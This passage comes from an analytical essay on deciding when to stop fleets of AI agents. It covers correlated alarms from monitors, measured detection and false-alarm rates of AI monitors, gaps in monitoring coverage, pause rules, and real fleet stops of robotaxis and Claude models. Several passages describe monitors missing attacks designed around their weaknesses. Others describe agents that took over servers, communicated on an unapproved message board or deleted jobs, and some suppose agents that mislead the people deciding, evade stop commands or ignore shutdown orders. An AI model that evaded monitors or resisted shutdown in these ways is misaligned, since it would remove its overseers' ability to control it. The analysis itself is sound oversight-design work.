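For alarms, the effective number is only an approximation, and it can greatly overstate the strength of the evidence. Five independent alarms would make danger practically certain, but if r is 0.2 and errors follow the model above, five alarms leave the chance of danger at about one in three. The formula works well when an operator averages the monitors' scores, but badly for rare yes-or-no alarms, because an occasional event can set off every monitor at once even when the correlation is modest.

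If 1,000 copies had independent triggers with this false-alarm rate, 200 would almost never misfire on the same day. So 200 alarms in one day almost certainly have a common cause, which might be an attack or a new log format. If harmless common causes are ten times as frequent as dangerous ones, and both set off about the same number of triggers, the chance of danger is only about 9 percent. The operator would learn more by rerunning one copy's task without the suspicious file than by waiting for another 200 copies to open it.

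### How often different models err together

A company might use monitors from different developers, hoping their alarms will be independent. Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, though when answering exam questions and making forecasts rather than when raising alarms.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It compared every pair of models on each of two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, pairs agreed 60 percent of the time, while choosing randomly among the wrong answers would give 33 percent. On the other, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, pairs agreed 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

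Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Buying monitors from two companies therefore doesn't guarantee much independence.

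Random choice is a lenient standard, because almost all models are prone to some of the same wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter one. It runs each model five times on every question, then compares the number of mistakes two models share with the number expected from how often the other models settle on the same wrong answer. This helps researchers tell whether two models are unusually alike. It matters less to a fleet operator, because an input that fools every monitor causes a shared false alarm whatever the reason.

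Shared mistakes can be even more common in a specialized field. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 percent, but the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent.

These agreement rates can't serve as r, because they cover only questions that models got wrong and leave out how often the models fail on the same questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a figure better suited to the formula. It compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found correlations between their errors of 0.74 to 0.82, averaging 0.77. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training made almost no difference. Human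 forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

By the formula, those three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people would count as between 1.9 and 2.5. If false alarms were as strongly correlated as the models' forecasts, an alarm from another company's monitor would raise the estimated chance of danger only from 9 to about 11 percent. Forecasting is a very different task from spotting a dangerous agent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. But a company that assumes its monitors are independent should have test results to support this.

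### How often one model repeats its own decision

Copies of the same model should agree even more often, but not always, because a model generates its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, 20 times each, at four temperatures. Another AI model labeled each reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got different labels in different runs. At the lowest temperature, which removes almost all deliberate randomness, labels changed for 5 to 12 percent of requests, partly because the labeling model was inconsistent. At the highest, they changed for 13 to 24 percent.

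The runs still agreed far more often than chance would explain. One of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused 79 percent of the time. If its replies had been independent draws at that rate, only about 1 percent of the requests would have been refused all 20 times. But about 73 percent of them got the same label all 20 times.

Most of the disagreement was over borderline requests. Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 runs agreed. By that measure, 89 percent of requests involving copyright were unstable, compared with none of those involving self-harm. The copies in a fleet may therefore disagree about an ambiguous input, but nearly all of them may react the same way to an input that looks clearly dangerous, even if it isn't.

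Rerunning a trigger can show the operator that a case is borderline, for example if it fires in 11 runs out of 20. But if it fires in all 20, the operator still knows only that the model consistently reacts this way, not whether it is right. Larsen's models were much smaller than the ones that run commercial agents, and they saw identical text each time. Copies in a real fleet have different tasks and histories, so they would probably agree somewhat less.

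*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, warns that any given version might have "harmful values or mistaken views". People need to be able to find and correct such problems before they spread. The document therefore asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, including instructions to stop an action, even when Claude is confident in its reasoning. The same caution applies to an alarm on which 1,000 copies agree, because they could all share the same mistaken view.

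### What monitors catch and what they flag

Published figures for the monitors that AI companies use can look contradictory. Axios reported that Anthropic's monitoring caught 50 percent of malicious behavior. It also reported that half of 40 simulated attacks went undetected in all ten trials, while the monitoring caught only eight every time. Axios attributed its account of the system to Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, but the report's appendix on monitoring contains none of these figures and gives much higher detection rates.

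A later report by Anthropic, from April 2026, gives rates for the monitors it used with a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The table shows results from both reports. Where the April report covers two versions of a monitor, the table uses the newer one.

| Model under watch | What the monitor checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 simulated subtle attacks | 91% |
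| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 attacks from outside researchers | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37 simpler attacks | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Artificial records of dangerous or scheming behavior | 100% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | A hard set of test cases | 87% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | The best attack strategy a METR tester found | About 0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Ordinary internal traffic | 1% |

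A monitor's hit rate evidently depends on who designs the attacks. The hit rate of 0.99 in the calculation above is realistic for clumsy misconduct but far too high for an agent that knows the monitor's weaknesses. However, Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to exploit those weaknesses reliably.

The figures in Axios may come from a different test. They fit together if 50 percent is the share of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once in ten trials. In that case, it caught between 23 and 47 percent of attacks in an average trial. If the trials had been independent, only about three of the 40 attacks would have gone undetected in all ten, even at the lower rate, but 20 did. A monitor that misses an attack once will probably miss it again, so ten passes by the same monitor are much less useful than ten monitors.

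False alarms are a bigger obstacle to stopping a fleet automatically. The monitor for Opus 4.6 raised about 10,000 flags a week, or roughly one a minute, although it was guaranteed to check only a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. The fleet would hardly run if every flag stopped it. Anthropic instead used another model to discard common kinds of false alarm, then summarized the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records a week.

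The April report allows an estimate of such a filter's effect. Suppose one record in 10,000 is dangerous and the monitor flags 95 percent of dangerous records and 1 percent of the rest. A flagged record then has less than a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. The filter discarded 95 percent of flags, but in a small test it kept four of the five dangerous records that staff had planted. At those rates, a flagged record that passes the filter would have about a 13 percent chance of being dangerous. That is a large improvement, though five records give only a rough idea of how many real dangers the filter discards. In two real incidents, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but neither flag reached a researcher.

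GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* criticizes companies' reporting for this reason. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag simulated attacks, but outsiders also need to know how often those flags pass the later filters and reach a person. Similarly, OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident calls the company's monitors "very effective" at flagging the agents' conduct in hindsight, but gives no false-alarm rate.

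### What silence tells

The absence of an alarm is also evidence. If a monitor checks all of the agents' activity and catches 99 percent of dangers, a day without an alarm lowers the chance of danger from one in 10,000 to about one in a million. But if it checks only 0.2 percent of the activity, and the danger shows up in only one place, a day without an alarm leaves the chance almost unchanged.

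According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), which summarizes the company's full report, Anthropic's monitors checked all of some kinds of internal traffic but only 0.2 percent of others. The cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all happened where coverage was 0.2 percent. In another incident, an agent that no monitor covered deleted a large number of computing jobs, and staff found out only because of the deletion.

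A monitor can also be silent because someone has switched it off. For eleven months, Anthropic's filters against biological misuse did not run on traffic from contractors who supplied human feedback. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged, so the lack of alarms on that traffic was no evidence that misuse wasn't happening. A later review of stored records found no sign of worrying misuse.

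Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Even so, before dismissing an alarm because other monitors raised none, an operator should check that those monitors were running and could see the same activity.

### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

Responders often have to act before they know whether an alarm is true. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, they must pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they establish within half an hour of being paged that the alert is false. That activity may be a single run or most of a fleet.

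The new rule puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants a run to continue after a severe alert. After the alert of June 27 during OpenAI's ExploitGym test, that burden was on anyone who wanted to stop the test, and the on-call staff let it continue.

Whether a pause is justified depends on how much harm a needless pause would do compared with letting a real danger continue. Staff who stop a run only when they are 95 percent sure of danger are treating a needless pause as 19 times as bad as letting a real danger continue. Letting the run continue only when they are 95 percent sure the alarm is false reverses that ratio, and this second rule is much easier to defend for tests that no customer is waiting for. After a single alarm with a 9 percent chance of being real, a pause is worthwhile if letting a real danger continue would do more than about ten times the harm of a needless pause.

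The half hour is useful because staff can rule out many false alarms in that time. Suppose they can rule out nine in ten false alarms and never rule out a real one. Out of 11 alarms, one is real and ten are false, and after half an hour the real one and one false one remain. Half of the pauses are then justified, compared with one in 11 if staff had paused at every alarm.

Investigating before pausing gives any real danger an extra half hour. The agents' takeover of Hugging Face's servers lasted almost 13 hours, so half an hour would have been about 4 percent of it. With a faster danger, it makes more sense to pause first and investigate afterwards. At the same 9 percent chance that the danger is real, pausing first is worthwhile if half an hour of real danger would do more than about ten times the harm of a needless half-hour pause.

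The rule doesn't clearly cover alerts that are accurate but seem unimportant. The June 27 alert was accurate, since the agents were using a message board, but staff underestimated what that meant. On a strict reading, the rule would have required a pause if the alert had counted as severe, but a looser reading would have let staff call it a false positive because they thought the activity was harmless. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring responders to show both that the monitor was mistaken and that the activity is safe.

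Firm rules can force a pause that everyone on the call thinks is silly. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to rules in Claude's behavior, but make an exception where errors would have severe consequences or individual judgment may not be reliable enough. That exception also applies to on-call engineers who have half an hour in the middle of the night to understand what hundreds of agents are doing.

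Repeated false alarms can also make responders less likely to follow the rule. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that employees who had to approve agents' commands had become less careful, probably because almost none of the commands turned out to be malicious. Responders who have correctly dismissed ten severe alerts may dismiss the eleventh out of habit. A company can guard against this by planting test alerts and having someone else review the alerts that responders dismiss.

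If all the alarms come from copies of one monitor, their number should have little effect on the burden of proof, because a thousand are not much harder to explain away than one. Responders should spend the half hour looking for a different kind of evidence, such as whether money has left an account or a server has issued credentials that nobody requested. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* similarly says that security controls must prevent, detect and limit an attack independently of one another.

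OpenAI's longer-term aim of fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues would remove the half hour in which staff can clear false alarms. With the single monitor described above, ten out of 11 automatic shutdowns would be needless. For half of them to be justified, OpenAI would need a monitor that raises a false alarm on only one safe day in 10,000, or two monitors whose errors have a correlation of no more than about 0.1. The forecasting results suggest that the errors of two language models could be much more correlated than that, so at least one of the two signals should probably come from something else, such as a log of which credentials the agents have used. Automatic shutdown is easiest to justify for dangers that can do most of their harm within half an hour, because staff could not check the alarm in time anyway.

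## What an abrupt stop costs

How sure a company should be before it stops a fleet depends on how much harm the stop would do. Three stops between December 2025 and July 2026 give some evidence about that harm. Waymo's driverless taxis stood at dead traffic lights during a blackout in San Francisco until the company took the whole fleet off the road. About 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in moving traffic in the Chinese city of Wuhan. A government order led Anthropic to switch off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer.

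| | San Francisco | Wuhan | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Too many requests for remote help | A "system failure" | A government order |
| Scale | 1,593 stops by up to 829 cars, then the whole service | About 100 of 1,000 cars, then the whole service | Both models, all customers |
| Duration | One evening | Up to two hours for passengers | 19 days |
| Main harm | Blocked roads and emergency crews | Trapped passengers, reported collisions | Lost access |
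| Fallback | Remote staff, then crews to move cars | Police and company staff | Older and rival models |
| Recovery | Most service back the next day | Partial service after four months | Fable back with tighter safeguards |

In both cities, some of the taxis stopped wherever they happened to be, and the company then withdrew the rest of the fleet on purpose. The first, partial stop did nearly all the harm on the roads.

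### San Francisco: too many cars asking for help

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, but before going it sometimes asks a remote staff member to confirm that it can, and it stands still until someone answers. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on as a precaution, and they had worked well in smaller outages.

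A check like this causes almost no delay when it is rare. Suppose 800 cars share a remote staff who can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car sends one request per 100 minutes of driving, staff get eight requests a minute and can answer them immediately. If each car sends one every 20 minutes, staff can just keep up. But if that rate doubles to one every ten minutes, 800 moving cars would send 80 requests a minute, and a queue forms. It stops growing only when 400 cars are waiting, because the 400 still moving then send 40 requests a minute. By then half the fleet is stopped at intersections, and each request takes about ten minutes to answer.

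In a January filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described something similar. The company noticed the first dark signals around noon but had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and worked faster to park the cars or return them to the depot.

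City officials gave a different account of the afternoon. Mary Ellen Carroll, San Francisco's emergency management director, told a hearing of the city's supervisors on March 2, 2026, that trouble with the cars had begun almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If she is right, suspending the service earlier would have prevented more of the disruption. Waymo told the hearing that it had relied on the utility's estimates of when power would return, which turned out to be too early, and that it had wanted passengers to finish their trips.

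Waymo's filing lists 1,593 stops of at least two minutes among the 829 cars that were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m., or about two stops per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) counted stops as cars when it wrote after the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. More than 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and the rest are consistent with SFCTA's count of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

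Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and more than three-quarters of those crossings involved no long wait, even if all 1,593 stops were at dark signals. But the stops added up to at least 53 hours of standing still, and according to SFCTA, at least three stopped cars got in the way of emergency services. They held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

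City staff trying to get the stalled cars moved called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor eventually contacted the company's leaders himself. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo had about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, but the company wouldn't tell the supervisors how that compared with the size of its fleet. Waymo also declined to say how long its stalled cars had blocked traffic, which is the figure an outsider would most need to estimate the harm.

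Waymo has since let staff mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for fewer confirmations, and has added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead signals. The first change matters more because it removes the cause of the queue. The alert could have saved at most about 55 minutes in December, the time between the surge in requests and the suspension. Waymo also told the hearing that it now keeps a line open to city officials during large events.

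### Wuhan: a stop in the middle lane

On the evening of March 31, 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about driverless taxis that had stopped in the road and could not move. The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese technology company Baidu.

The police confirmed only that numerous cars had stopped, that early findings pointed to a system failure, that the cause was still under investigation, and that all the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) attributes the usual figure of at least 100 cars to a traffic officer in a video. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in the city, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026), so roughly one in ten stopped. Some were in the middle lanes of ring roads.

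数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) reports a more specific cause: the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a "minimal risk" strategy of stopping on the spot. If so, the safeguard worked as designed, but the design wrongly assumed that the spot would be safe. The same article reports several rear-end collisions, which must have been minor if the police were right about injuries. In early September Baidu still had not disclosed the cause or the repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

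The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, and local media reported that some stayed in their cars for nearly two hours. FintecDaily quotes one passenger who reached an employee within seconds of pressing the emergency button. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), the system hung up on another passenger each time he pressed the button, and he called the company more than 20 times before anyone answered. These are only two accounts, but an overloaded call center would produce such uneven response times.

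Apollo Go suspended all its Wuhan rides the next day. By early August it was carrying passengers again, but only in three districts, where traffic was lighter than in the center. The company lost far more business to the suspension than to the failure itself. FintecDaily reports a peak of 20 rides per car per day. If 1,000 cars had averaged half of that, they would have given about 1.2 million rides in four months, whereas the stop on March 31 interrupted perhaps a hundred.

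For the people of Wuhan, the difference was probably much smaller, because they could still make most of those 1.2 million trips in a taxi with a driver. Two years earlier, residents had protested that Apollo Go would put taxi drivers out of work.

Regulators responded with measures for the whole industry but did not stop it. Officials from three ministries met in April and called for orderly road testing (CGTN, 2026). China also stopped issuing new licenses, so companies could not add cars, begin new tests or move into new cities, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). Two of Baidu's rivals, Pony AI and WeRide, said their existing services were running normally. By July 23 China was granting permits again, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*.

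The freeze was a measured response. The regulators did not know whether other companies' cars would also stop in traffic if they lost their connection, so they limited how many more people that fault could affect, without removing a service people already used. A draft national standard completed in June would address the fault itself by requiring a car's onboard system to handle a bad connection or a failure of remote help.

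### Fable 5 and Mythos 5: a stop with substitutes

On Friday, June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. The order required the company to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for everyone that evening.

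The government was concerned that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) explains that Fable 5 is built on Mythos, and that its safeguards are meant to keep the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. *Fable's Return and Fallout* traces the order to researchers at Amazon, who had used Fable 5 to get information about carrying out a cyberattack.

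Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputed that this justified a recall. It said the demonstration the company had reviewed found only a few minor flaws, all of them already known, and that other public models could find them too. The government's letter gave no details, so outsiders had little information to judge by. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards against the Amazon researchers' technique. We would expect this if the weakness was real but fixable, though a company might also add safeguards just to end a dispute.

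The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying, presumably because it could not quickly tell which customers were foreign nationals. A company that can't identify the users covered by such an order can comply only by cutting off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, raises the question of whether AI companies and their customers now need ways to check users' nationality.

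Anthropic apologized to its customers for the disruption but didn't estimate what it had cost them. Kahn said investors might become less interested in Anthropic's planned share sale if the government could single out its models.

Most customers were probably able to cope. All of Anthropic's other models kept running, including Claude Opus 4.8, its most capable model apart from the two it had withdrawn. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also available. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most customers could go back to whatever they had been using the week before. The stop would have been much harder on a customer that had spent a year fitting its agents to Fable 5.

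A substitute that can do a stopped model's work may also be able to do the same harm, which complicates the case for fleet-wide stops. If Anthropic was right that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, switching off Fable 5 did little to prevent this particular misuse. To prevent it, the government would have had to stop those models too, leaving customers with no substitute. This matters less if the danger comes from a defect in one model, such as a tendency to cheat, because a substitute from another company may not have that defect.

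The two models came back in stages. On June 26 the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for selected government organizations. On July 1 Fable 5 returned to the public with new safeguards and a permanent fallback to Opus 4.8 for some cybersecurity requests. Some users soon complained that the model now refused basic biology questions and restricted more of their coding work. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding would go to the weaker model and promised to get better at recognizing legitimate requests. These restrictions were far less disruptive than a complete stop, but they continued to affect customers after the stop had ended.

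### Does the loss grow faster than the number stopped?

Opponents of simultaneous stops argue that stopping twice as many agents does more than twice the harm. The two taxi failures support this for cases where stopped agents need help from the same people. Waymo's remote staff, hotline and retrieval crews could each handle only a few stalled cars at a time. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless vehicle safety, blamed an "operational management failure" in dealing with so many requests at once, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*.

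Stalled cars can also make each other harder to clear. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, observed that some of the robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. If the software treats each car's request separately, an assistant could clear a car to go while another stalled Waymo is blocking it.

A blocked road also does more harm if the alternatives are blocked too. Suppose an ambulance can take any of three roads to a hospital, and stalled cars have an independent 10 percent chance of blocking each one. All three are blocked, and the ambulance can't get through, one time in 1,000. If twice as many cars stall and the chance for each road rises to 20 percent, this happens eight times in 1,000.

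But some losses grow more slowly. A second car that stalls behind the first in the same lane may add hardly any delay. A passenger who can easily find another ride loses a few minutes, no matter how many robotaxis are off the road.

Passengers can find another ride more easily when other services have spare capacity. San Francisco seems to have some. An Uber and Lyft driver quoted in KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* said that she sometimes waited more than 20 or 30 minutes for a passenger while empty Waymos stood nearby. On an ordinary day, drivers like her could pick up many of Waymo's passengers if its cars stopped. She was protesting because she thought robotaxis would put drivers like her out of business, and if they do, the same stop will leave more passengers without a ride.

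The evidence suggests that losses stay small as long as helpers and substitutes can keep up, then rise steeply once they can't. A smooth rule, such as a loss that grows with the square of the fraction stopped, only roughly approximates this pattern. We can't establish the shape of the curve from these three stops, because they differ in much more than size.

The fraction of the fleet that stops can be a poor guide to the loss. About a tenth of Apollo Go's Wuhan fleet stopped on March 31, causing chaos on the ring roads. The whole fleet was off the next day, and traffic was fine, as far as anyone has reported. Anthropic stopped every copy of two models, but many of their users could open another model in the same app. A better measure is how much essential work nobody else can do, plus how much the stopped agents obstruct everyone else.

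### Where the agents stop and who takes over

In San Francisco, the stopping place mattered more than the fallback. Thousands of spare taxis would have got passengers home sooner that evening, but with Waymo's cars stalled in the same places, the ambulance would still have been 40 minutes late. If every Waymo that needed help had pulled over to the curb, the ambulance would have got through, even with no spare taxis. Many people would have been stranded, which is unpleasant but rarely dangerous. The stopping place also mattered more in Wuhan, where passengers sat in stationary cars with traffic passing on both sides.

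Waymo's shutdown of its service that evening supports this. The company told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to the depots in waves. It said that most trips under way were completed first, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). The order took more cars out of service, but it helped fix the problem. If Waymo had ordered an instant halt, the cars still moving would also have been left in the middle of the road.

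Smith has argued for years that the engineering standard for automated driving should set minimum requirements for where a car may stop. The standard requires a level 4 car, the level that robotaxi companies claim, to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. Smith thinks a car that simply pauses in a busy lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at a lower level.

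Pulling over takes time, though, and some faults are too dangerous to wait. If a faulty update made cars fail to detect pedestrians, even stopping in the middle lane would be better than driving another half-mile. An operator therefore needs two commands, one that lets each agent reach a safe place and one that halts it immediately. The operator should use the second only if letting the agent run for a few more minutes is more dangerous than stopping it where it is.

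With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the fallback was more important. A model that stops answering questions doesn't get in anyone's way, so most of the harm comes from work that doesn't get done. But software agents can obstruct others too. Suppose a travel agent's AI reserves the last 40 rooms in a hotel for a conference and stops before it pays. Nobody else can book the rooms until the reservation expires. If 1,000 such agents stopped at once, a city's hotels could look full while many rooms were empty. The remedy is the software equivalent of pulling over, such as a reservation that lapses after ten minutes unless the agent renews it.

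In the first hours after a halt, most of the harm depends on where the agents stopped, because nobody has yet been able to clear the obstruction. After that, it depends on how well other people and systems can do the agents' work. Wuhan managed for four months without most of its robotaxis because it still had taxis, but a hospital that had let its purchasing staff go might not manage for four days without its AI agents.

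### Do prepared users lose less?

Supporters of fleet-wide stops can reply that much of this harm comes from poor preparation. If users keep a fallback ready and operators plan where their agents will stop, a complete stop does little enough harm to be worth using even when the evidence of danger is weak.

There is some evidence for this. Elon Musk said that Tesla's robotaxis in San Francisco were unaffected by the blackout. He is not a neutral source on a competitor's failure, but the claim is plausible because those cars had human drivers. A driver in every car is about the best fallback possible, but it removes most of the savings from automation. Fable 5's customers had a much cheaper fallback, because the older models were already running and most customers knew how to use them.

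The same point applies to businesses that run agents. Suppose a company handles $200,000 of orders a day through one model, and keeping a second model set up and tested costs $50,000 a year. If the second model can handle 80 percent of the orders, it saves $160,000 of orders each day the first is off. At a 20 percent margin, that is $32,000 of profit a day, so the company breaks even if the first model is off for a little over a day and a half each year. The profit saved during a 19-day stop like the one in June would cover the cost of the second model for about 12 years.

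But a company can easily be less prepared than it thinks. Waymo had trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars, and had a hotline, remote assistants and a rule for dark traffic lights. These measures worked for a single stalled car and even for a small outage, but failed when hundreds of cars needed help in the same hour. A company that tests its backup model with ten agents when demand is low could make the same mistake, especially if its competitors would switch to the same backup on the same day.

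Koopman called the failure in San Francisco "entirely foreseeable", and there had been warnings. In late 2024 a committee that advised the US Department of Transportation recommended emergency plans for transport systems. In October 2025, two months before the blackout, Smith and Matthew Wansley published a paper calling for planning that accounted for overwhelmed remote staff. They also recommended that regulators make robotaxi companies take part in simulated emergencies.

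Preparing for one cause of a stop may not help with the next. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Traffic lights were not the problem this time, so marking the area as blacked out would have made no difference. General preparations, such as having enough tow trucks and staff, would have helped both times.

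Being able to stop only part of a service also helps. In November, California ordered Waymo off the state's freeways because of an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported that Waymo connected the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. City streets are the fallback, so many passengers lose only the extra time a slower route takes. Regulators could limit the order to freeways because they knew where the trouble had occurred.

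More basically, the reply applies only to users. People who depend on an agent can arrange a substitute, but in San Francisco and Wuhan some of the people at greatest risk were not customers. They were waiting for an ambulance or driving behind a car that suddenly stopped. They could not prepare, so their safety depended on whether the operator had built cars that could move out of the way without a network connection or a response from staff.

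## Whether a stop would be ordered and would reach every agent

A justified stop helps only if someone orders it, the command reaches every place where the agents run, and each copy halts. If each step succeeds nine times out of ten and the failures are unrelated, the whole stop succeeds about 73 percent of the time. But the failures may well be related, because a capable agent could mislead the people who decide, run copies that the command doesn't reach, and ignore an instruction to stop.

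### Why people hesitate

A needless stop does visible harm, and people know who ordered it. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a fleet is about to do $100 million of damage, and that stopping it would cost $10 million. Stopping is the better choice because it prevents $20 million of damage on average. But four times out of five, the stop will turn out to have been needless, and the manager will have to explain the $10 million cost.

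O'Brien and colleagues give further reasons why a developer might hesitate to shut down a model. A shutdown can break customers' applications and drive them to a rival, and a company that withdraws a model as a precaution may fall behind less careful competitors. A developer whose contracts promise 99.9 percent availability would also breach them after about nine hours of shutdown in a year. O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions into such contracts, so that a developer has less reason to rush a dangerous model back into service.

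*Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people might not press a shutdown button even if it worked. Its main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. The comparison is loose, because Altman had employees and investors who could campaign for him. But a widely used model would also have supporters among the businesses that depended on it.

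A fallback makes the decision easier. If it cut the cost of the manager's stop from $10 million to $1 million, stopping would be worthwhile at a 1 percent chance of danger instead of 10 percent. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to limit the harm to customers partly because this makes it easier to act as a precaution. Gruetzemacher makes the same argument about governments. He thinks leaders are more likely to shut down networks or power if they know that food and medicine supplies would continue.

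However, if stops are less disruptive, there will also be more needless ones. A manager who stops the fleet whenever the chance of danger reaches 1 percent will usually find that there was no danger, and colleagues may take the next alarm less seriously.

Who is allowed to order a stop also matters. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Andon cord at Toyota, which lets any worker stop the production line. In one of their invented cases, the chief executive is asleep at 5 a.m., and the head of the security team checks the company's plan and shuts the model down without further approval. Restarting can require more people. After AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of them. A rule that lets one worried person stop the work but requires several to agree to restart it suits a fleet that is taking tests. The same rule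 is riskier for a fleet that orders drugs for hospitals, unless the hospitals have a fallback.

### What false alarms do to the next decision

Most research on how false alarms affect people's later behavior uses weather and traffic warnings. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had students decide before each night whether to salt a town's roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000. A computer aid recommended salting on some nights, but the temperature often stayed above freezing.

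Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment with 354 participants. At the normal setting, 29 of the aid's 45 recommendations (64 percent) were false alarms. When the aid gave nine more false alarms, raising the share to 68 percent, students followed its advice less often, trusted it less and earned less. The advice was still worth following on average, because about a third of the recommendations were correct and salting paid for itself if the chance of a freeze was above one in five.

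The effect was moderate, and lowering the false-alarm rate slightly below normal made no significant difference to compliance. Giving students the probability of a freeze helped more. An alarm about a fleet could likewise state the probability of danger, such as 9 percent. Responders who expect ten false alarms for each real one have less reason to stop trusting the alarm after three false ones.

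Even one false alarm may slow people's response to the next alert. In a driving experiment reported in *False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles*, drivers who had received two correct alerts moved over more quickly at the third than drivers who had received false ones. It made no difference whether they had received one false alarm or two. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often despite different false-alarm rates.

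Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes the town of Carnation, where an evacuation alarm kept going off by mistake. Each time, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found nobody else coming. One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real.

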